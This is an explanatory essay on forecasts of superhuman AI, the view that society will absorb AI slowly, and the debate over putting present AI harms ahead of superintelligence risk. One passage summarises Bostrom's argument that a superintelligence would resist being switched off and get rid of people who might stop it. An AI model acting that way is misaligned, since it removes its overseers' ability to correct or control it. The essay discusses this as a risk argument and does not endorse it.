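Exponential growth reduces the effect of the chosen threshold on the forecast date. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, raising the threshold from a month to 100 years makes the task 1,200 times longer but delays the date by only about three and a half years.

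Doublings that keep getting shorter have a large effect too. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, AI's time horizon reaches a work-year in about 25 months, in mid-2028, and becomes infinite by autumn 2029. This acceleration is the poorly measured input that METR singled out in its note.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought the recent pace would more likely than not slow within a year or two. He thought it probably came from companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting scored. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the computing power for training, companies can't keep increasing it at the same rate. METR's November figure of 3.6 months per doubling shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

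### How the project's dates have moved

The group became famous in April 2025 for a scenario called *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027 and has two endings, one in which companies race on and one in which they slow down. The team thought 2027 was the single most likely year, which is different from the median date, but many readers took it as the forecast. If the chance of arrival peaks in 2027 and then tails off over several decades, most of the probability can still lie after 2027.

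Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 at the time, and Lifland's was 2031. Co-author Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median had moved while they were writing. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change".

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since published these medians. By AGI, which they also call Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

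| Forecast from | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The dates moved later during 2025, mostly because the forecasters corrected their model. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder, went from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In the old model, software progress didn't get harder as people used up the easy ideas, and a bug exaggerated the speed-up. Slower growth in computing power and staff and accounting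 for the computing power that experiments need each added about a year. The remaining year came from revised estimates of other inputs.

Several newspapers then reported that the group had pushed back its prediction from 2027 to the 2030s. The newspapers were comparing the group's old most likely year with its new medians, which made the change look bigger than it was, as Lifland objected in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

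In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Assuming simple exponential growth, the lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings, so his impression of that one model accounts for about six months of a shift of roughly a year and a half.

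The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave each forecaster's range for an Automated Coder, an AI able to take over a company's coding. Lifland gave a 10% chance of one by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Kokotajlo's dates for the same probabilities were January 2027 and April 2030. The group is known for early forecasts, but Lifland still saw a 10% chance that AI would not reach this point by October 2070.

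Three months later, the whole team brought its forecasts forward by much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect SAR to arrive in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate, published days earlier, of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. The team tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date.

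| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of general AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

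The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on information about a single company. If METR's estimate is too high, or Anthropic's staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early. However, most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier.

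The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. Since August, the project has stated its dates on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters also call for companies to pause, followed by an international agreement, and the forecast would no longer apply if that happened.

Lifland's earlier revisions all brought his AGI forecast closer, a sign that he was underrating some of the evidence. His median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. Since then it has moved later and then earlier. Movement in both directions is a better sign than a steady drift, but swings of several years within eighteen months suggest that nobody should plan around a single update.

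### Company leaders and other forecasters

The heads of the leading AI companies have been giving early dates for some time, in widely varying wording. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in 2026 or 2027. It is hard to tell how sure the company was, because its wording was inconsistent. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that some statements from Anthropic and Amodei used phrases like "we expect", which suggests a probability above 50%, while others were less firm. Redwood Research itself expected the prediction to turn out clearly false by mid-2027.

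Sam Altman of OpenAI told the German newspaper Die Welt in late 2025 that he would be "very surprised" if there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030, according to Fortune. That is much easier to achieve than AI that beats people at everything, since chess programs already do something people can't.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in March 2025 that AGI was "5–10 years" away. At an AI summit in India in 2026, he said "maybe within five years" and thought it would take one or two more breakthroughs. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists that prediction as missed. Musk has also put AGI at the end of 2026, though he gave xAI's Grok 5 model only about a 10% chance of achieving it.

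Forecasters outside the companies have been moving towards the same dates. Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if the speed-up is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but did not offer this as a median forecast.

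In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds it much more likely than before that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow. More research labour has already sped up progress without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments. This counts against the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck, though a shortage could still slow progress later. SAR might therefore arrive in 2027 and superintelligence several years after that.

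Some people who find the evidence persuasive still think the AI Futures Project's forecasts are too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that others now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Still, if nobody slows down, he would be surprised if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028.

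### Doubts about the short dates

Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, and sceptics think this undermines any forecast based on them. The gap Naam found between METR's benchmark and in-house work at OpenAI and Google amounts to about five doublings. At four months per doubling, this would delay the work-year date from mid-2029 to early 2031, which is still a few years away rather than several decades.

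The delay stays that short only if real work improves at the same rate as the benchmark. Real work may improve more slowly, because companies can easily train AI on tasks that a computer can grade, but nobody can quickly grade whether a research direction was worth pursuing. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's November model to allow for this. It assumes that AI's ability to judge whether a measured gain has real value improves at one-sixth the speed of its other research judgment. TED-AI then arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if the speeds are equal. A fraction lower than one-sixth would push the date back further.

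People who agree about almost everything else also disagree about how much to trust benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. Two forecasters could predict the same test scores for 2028 and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, so higher scores alone won't settle the disagreement.

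The project's own forecasters admit that the threshold is also a weak point. Kokotajlo wondered whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. By August the team doubted that any finite horizon was the right threshold, and preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2 and the uplift at full automation at 20. In this extrapolation, the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so it has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of five months per doubling, full automation would arrive in May 2028.

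This method depends much less on the threshold. Replacing 20 with 32, the median in the project's full model, delays the date by only three or four months. But the date now depends heavily on the estimate of current uplift. Kokotajlo's rough lower limit of 1.04 would put it in spring 2030, while the figure of 4 from a survey of Anthropic's staff would put it in autumn 2027. The method is still an improvement on one that relied on a guess about the future, because researchers can measure current uplift.

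Company leaders' forecasts may be biased less by their interest in early dates than by who chooses to work at these companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join a company that is betting on them. Leaders can therefore be sincere and still be a biased sample. Kokotajlo and colleagues give some weight, though not much, to what company researchers say. If nobody at these companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

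Commercial interest is a poor explanation for the AI Futures Project's dates, since the group wants the companies to stop. A better objection is that people in AI safety are biased towards early dates. Lifland used to make this objection himself, and in 2021 it led him to keep his median at 2060. A year later he moved it to 2050, after AI had done far better on mathematics and general knowledge tests than he or other forecasters had predicted.

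## The view that society will absorb AI slowly

Someone can accept an early date for superhuman AI researchers and still expect mass automation to take decades. The AI Futures Project forecasts what AI will be able to do, but many economists and some computer scientists think most of the delay before mass automation comes after AI has the necessary abilities, while companies turn them into products, people learn to use those products and employers reorganise the work.

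The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades. This is their median expectation, and they did not put probabilities on it.

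Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In a guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they told readers that neither a disappointing release such as GPT-5 nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to change their minds about the view. That makes it hard to test against AI news, but they have made some predictions that could turn out to be wrong. They said the world in 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

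### From invention to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which companies, laws and habits change in response to it. In a World Bank talk based on the essay, Narayanan gave an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some limits on its speed.

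| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Product development | AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Making a capable system reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, safety concerns |
| Reorganisation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Company structures, laws and norms |

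The electrification of factories shows how long the last stage can take. A steam-powered factory ran on one engine that drove every machine through belts, so owners stacked the floors around it and placed some machines to suit the engine. History News Network recounts that when owners first replaced the engine with an electric dynamo, they kept this layout and productivity barely improved. Eventually they realized they could redesign the whole factory on a single floor. According to Devine (1983), electric motors provided about 78% of the power for driving machinery in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory.

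Steam also took time to raise productivity. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that its effect became noticeable only after 1830, partly because the industries using it were at first a small fraction of the economy.

People may not use a new AI ability even if a company makes it available to hundreds of millions of them overnight. According to the newsletter guide, almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

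### Benchmarks and jobs

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, argues that benchmark gains are weak evidence of automation. Benchmarks use well-defined, easily graded tasks, but a job also involves working out what a customer meant, remembering why the team rejected an earlier idea and noticing when an assignment is a mistake. A model whose score rises from 40% to 90% has become much better at the part of the job that fits in a benchmark, but it may have hardly improved at the rest.

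Narayanan gives the example of the bar exam, which AI can pass, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Reliability is another problem, because a job strings many tasks together. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Erdil doesn't think AI's effects will stay small. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 he and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of "explosive growth" by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Someone can therefore reject this year's benchmark results as evidence of automation and still expect AI to transform the economy eventually.

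### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest alone. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its original time, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the other 20% would take as long as before, so the job could be at most five times faster.

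| Share of work sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once AI is good at most of a job, becoming superhuman at the same tasks may do little to shorten the job. If AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, the whole job gets done 3.6 times as fast. Speeding up that same 80% a hundredfold raises the figure only to 4.8, while speeding up 95% of the work tenfold raises it to 6.9. This is the best argument against inferring rapid automation from rapid AI progress.

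Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up steps that weren't causing the delay. Earlier technologies have already made many of the easy steps fast, and regulation or other outside constraints tend to slow the rest. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. In law, competition can offset the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write three times as many arguments, each lawyer is more productive but the case doesn't end any sooner.

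### What changed by November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised parts of their position. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL and sorted opinion on AI by whether people take its power to transform society seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. Many AI chief executives take only AI's power seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing progress in capabilities. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously often end up defending existing institutions as they are. The three authors place themselves in the "missing quadrant" of people who take both seriously.

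Their views have changed most on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it. They thought the field was nowhere close to it, and that an AI improving its own design could not remove obstacles outside itself. They admitted in a footnote to the guide that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026 this exception was part of the main argument. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote, said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He still didn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

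Four months later, STABL put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on its research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues now say they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they doubt the usual forecasts of self-improvement because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones, such as writing a research paper that expert reviewers would accept.

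Kapoor and colleagues also treat bottlenecks as something to remove. They call the prediction that AI will discover drugs faster but clinical trials will still take years only the "starting point" of the analysis. They ask what stops companies from testing drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators could change their procedures. They also criticise people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

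If people can reform a bottleneck, how long it lasts depends partly on politics, and history is a poorer guide to it. This weakens the case that society will take decades to absorb AI. Kapoor and colleagues still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of adoption more than AI's capabilities do.

### What economists forecast

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. His method is to multiply the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving. With made-up inputs of 5% of work and a 14% saving, the gain is 0.7% in total, or 0.07 points a year for ten years.

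Acemoglu's figure was so low because he judged that most tasks exposed to AI at the time were low in value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. He was estimating the effect of near-term adoption of 2024's AI, so his figure is a poor forecast for AI that can do far more. It was also disputed from the start. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made different assumptions about adoption and profitable tasks, and put the gain at between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points a year, the higher of which is nearly twenty times Acemoglu's figure.

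Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks, including all freelance software engineering, and robots can help in any home or factory. The average economist gave this scenario a 14% chance and a moderate one 47%.

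Even in the rapid scenario, the economists did not expect mass unemployment. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a technology commentator, lists their forecasts for it:

| US economy | 2025 | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
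| Wealth held by richest 10% | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

Karger and colleagues attribute only about half of the forecast fall in labor force participation, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists expected participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progressed slowly, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

Economists explained their growth forecasts by pointing to the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity, and to the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The economists were also very unsure. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey (2026).

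The survey closed before most of 2026's progress, so the economists would probably now give the rapid scenario more than a 14% chance. That alone would change their growth forecast only slightly. For 2050, they forecast growth of 2.5% a year overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. If we treat these medians as averages, raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would add only about 0.4 percentage points to the overall forecast. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. An economist who expects 3% growth and an AI researcher who expects 20% may therefore agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030.

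Newer economic forecasts treat AI mainly as a source of investment. Large US banks expect economic growth to slow from 2.6% in 2026 to between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027 as growth in AI investment passes its peak, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Bloomberg report. Goldman Sachs's chief US economist, David Mericle, does not expect AI to have a larger effect on employment before 2028. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed by the Financial Times and Chicago's Booth School most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later, and saw a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause.

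LEAP's panel expects more from AI than these figures suggest. In spring 2026, its experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be on the scale of electricity and another 35% chance that it would be greater, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, but electric motors took 45 years to become dominant in factories, and 2040 is only 18 years after ChatGPT's release.

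A few people are betting on much faster growth. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether US output per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a 20% chance. That is a high probability for growth more than twice the top of the economists' range for the rapid scenario.

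### Why it could go faster

The bottleneck formula assumes that people keep doing the same steps in the same way. If a hypothetical drug needs two years of laboratory work and eight years of trials, using AI to make the laboratory work 100 times faster cuts the total only from ten years to about eight. But if AI also predicts side effects so well that regulators accept trials half as long, the total falls to about four. New companies can also design their work around AI from the start, much as the owners of new factories could build for electric motors without tearing anything down.

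Redesign can't speed up everything. A doctor who wants to know whether patients relapse within five years may have to wait five years, and a company can't redesign a law that requires a human signature. But if AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the slow fifth takes up 71% of the remaining time, so everyone involved has a strong reason to speed it up. Anyone using the formula to forecast decades of delay has to show that this fifth will stay slow despite that incentive.

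Software should also spread faster than electric motors did. A factory owner had to buy motors, install wiring and often put up a new building, whereas an office worker can open an AI agent on a computer the company already owns. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that deployment is now nearly instant, but think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still need time to change how they work. They may be underestimating the effect, because an agent that can use the same email, files and software as an employee requires much less reorganisation than a chatbot does, and users have less to learn as agents become more capable.

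The most direct evidence for faster change is that AI companies' revenue has exceeded forecasts. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score because it shows that customers thought the product was worth paying for. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that companies that produce AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the US software industry's output. But it also finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that AI's effects on employment and productivity have been small so far.

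Narayanan and Kapoor can explain both findings, since customers can start paying long before they reorganise their work. Their view also implies that revenue could keep rising fast for many years while productivity grows at close to its usual rate. If productivity growth instead rises sharply within two or three years of the spending, electricity will have been the wrong comparison for AI.

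## Arguments over putting near-term failures of narrow systems first

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will outperform people at everything, but people have already lost money, work and occasionally their freedom because AI systems failed. Many researchers conclude that society should deal with these failures before it turns to superintelligence. Some of them think superintelligence is a long way off. Others would put present harms first however soon it might arrive, because they think people who are already suffering have a stronger claim to attention.

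### Who has argued for it

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of leading researchers to consider where their field was heading. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. One subgroup suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The panel still wanted more research on verifying how complex systems might behave.

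In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency" for action. He said that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published in September 2016 by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, took a similar position to the panel. Its 17 experts were asked to look only as far as 2030, and only at life in a typical North American city. The report found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", which someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 could accept. But its overview also makes a much stronger claim, that a race of superhuman robots is not "on the horizon or probably even possible". The experts also thought alarm could itself do harm by slowing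 AI down or driving it underground, which would hinder work on safety.

A month later the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended tackling existing security, privacy and safety risks while funding some longer-term research. According to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), President Obama told his national security team much the same, but saw "some prudence" in watching for signs of general intelligence.

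The council's covering letter called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates in that year's ESPAI gives HLMI about a 22% chance by 2036, which most people wouldn't call very unlikely.

The AAAI and Stanford reports are also not fully independent of each other. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists among its members five of Stanford's 17 experts, including the chair, and four of the seven people on the committee that appointed the experts.

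Andrew Ng, another member of the AAAI panel, came up with the best-known version of the argument. In early 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, he gave an interview that Splinter published as *The case against killer robots*. Ng was more worried about jobs, and said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

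A year later he shortened this to "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. The short version leaves out his reason. Ng had no objection to committees on the subject, but he didn't want to be on one. (He had already been on one.)

The argument became more political in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4. Its open letter cited a paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others, who objected to the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that the harms from "so-called AI are real and present" and come from the people and companies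 that deploy it. Their examples included exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media and power concentrated in a few hands. They called longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations, a dangerous ideology that ignores those harms. Much of their criticism concerns general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, so the position is no longer only about narrow ones.

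### Certain harms and a possible catastrophe

One argument for this priority is that narrow systems already harm people, which can be shown without a forecast. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna, a researcher at the institute Gebru founded, list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of Gebru's statement, called ignoring such harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

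Bender and Hanna also wrote that language models lack "the ability to reason". That claim has held up poorly, since leading models now complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. Their main argument still holds, because a wrongful arrest is just as harmful when the software behind it is more capable.

The usual reply is that a harm's size matters as well as its certainty. In 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no date or probability.

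Nick Bostrom gives a reason to think the loss could be permanent. He argues that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In his best-known example, a superintelligence told to make paperclips gets rid of the people who might stop it. Engineers can normally fix faulty software after it fails, but they couldn't fix a system that had prevented anyone from changing it.

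A small chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone can outweigh a large and certain harm. To use invented numbers, if the chance is 1% and about 8 billion people are alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives. A harm certain to kill 100,000 people a year for fifty years would kill 5 million.

This reasoning can justify almost anything. Suppose someone counts 10 million billion future people who will never live if humanity dies out. A project with a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction then saves a million lives on average, and ranks above a hospital programme that is certain to save 900,000. Nobody can tell a one-in-ten-billion chance from one a thousand times smaller, so the project linked to the largest imagined disaster comes out ahead.

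This objection is strongest when the probability of catastrophe is tiny, and many AI researchers don't think it is tiny. The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. A 5% risk would matter a great deal even to someone who cares only about people alive today.

But a large risk is only a good reason to fund a project if the project reduces it. A research programme that removed a thousandth of a 5% risk of human extinction would save 400,000 of today's 8 billion people on average, while one that removed a millionth would save 400. Nobody has measured which is closer, so the objection about made-up probabilities also applies to decisions about what to fund. People trying to stop wrongful arrests have at least some chance of counting how many occur.

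Some of the disagreement is moral, so no estimate will settle it. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that people may think they owe more to those alive today than to future generations, or that the worst off should come first. Someone with either view could accept the 5% figure and still work on wrongful arrests, although concern for the worst off is also a reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

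### What unreliable dates imply

Long-range AI forecasts have a poor record. The White House report notes that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. This record alone does not show that superintelligence is probably far away or that nobody should plan for it.

The unreliability of forecasts alone doesn't justify putting near-term failures first. A forecast can be too late as well as too early, so someone who trusts it less should take an early date more seriously. For example, if a hypothetical forecast for superintelligence follows a bell curve centred on 2060 with a typical error of 10 years, the chance of arrival before 2040 is about 2%. If the typical error is 30 years, the chance rises to about 25%.

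Most of the recent forecasts that Todd scored expected too little progress. That weakens the sceptic's argument for moving the centre of the curve later as well as widening it, which assumes that forecasters still mostly expect AI too soon.

The case for concern about superintelligence also depends less on when it arrives than critics sometimes assume. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who sat on both the AAAI and Stanford panels, used survey data to argue that superintelligence was no threat because experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never relied on it being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem is and whether anyone can usefully work on it yet.

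Still, people who gave superintelligence a low priority because it was centuries away now need a different argument. The AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027, and the forecasts of LEAP's more cautious experts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. People who put present harms first for reasons of justice don't have to change their minds, because their argument doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives.

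### Whether anyone can prepare

Ng's strongest point was that he didn't know how to work productively on superintelligence. Nobody in 2015 had a list of measures for it like the one Gebru and her co-authors propose. They want companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make it clear when media is synthetic, and answer for what their products do. Governments have regulated other industries in similar ways for decades.

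Russell thinks the Mars comparison is misleading because companies are trying to build general AI, while nobody is trying to overcrowd Mars. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he says a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Some research on later risks could start early too. The White House report that told officials to concentrate on present risks also discussed a list of research problems from a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noted at the time. In 2009, Horvitz and Selman of the AAAI panel had written that malicious software might one day use AI to study its victims and act against them in secret. They knew of no such attack, but the panel recommended research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

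Obama's approach of watching for signs and acting when they appear only works if the signs appear early enough. If preparation takes ten years and the first clear sign comes four years before superintelligence, people who wait for that sign will finish six years after superintelligence arrives. LEAP forecasts a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so if preparation takes thirteen years, even people who start in 2026 have a one-in-five chance of finishing after AGI arrives.

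These numbers don't show that early work will succeed, since researchers could spend ten years preparing for the wrong kind of machine. But some preparation, such as training inspectors and agreeing on how countries will check each other's claims, takes years however skilled the people doing it are.

### Competition for attention

Bender still thinks warnings about superintelligence draw attention away from present harms. In May 2026 she accused AI companies of in effect telling people to "look over here" while ignoring environmental damage and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Companies could benefit from this, since talking about the fate of humanity may help them avoid discussing issues such as their contractors' pay.

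Researchers have since tested whether one topic crowds out the other. It might not, because a lawyer who sues over wrongful arrests probably couldn't help verify the goals of a superintelligence, and an AI safety researcher might be useless in court. Money is easier to move between the topics than people are, so the trade-off is more serious for a foundation or a government than for most researchers.

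The White House report largely denied a trade-off, on the grounds that the right policies were almost the same either way. This is plausible for security testing or reliability research, but much less so for an international limit on training, which could be very expensive and would be hard to defend if superintelligence were impossible. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) suggests that a sudden catastrophe caused by superintelligence calls for central controls like those on nuclear weapons, while harms that build up gradually need regulators watching many separate industries. A legislature with little time for AI might have to choose between these two approaches.

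### Attempts to drop the division

Several researchers have tried to end the quarrel by describing it differently. Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two sides had more in common than they thought. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed instead separating people who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting from those who want it to benefit society. The second group could work together on professional norms, technical research and policy.

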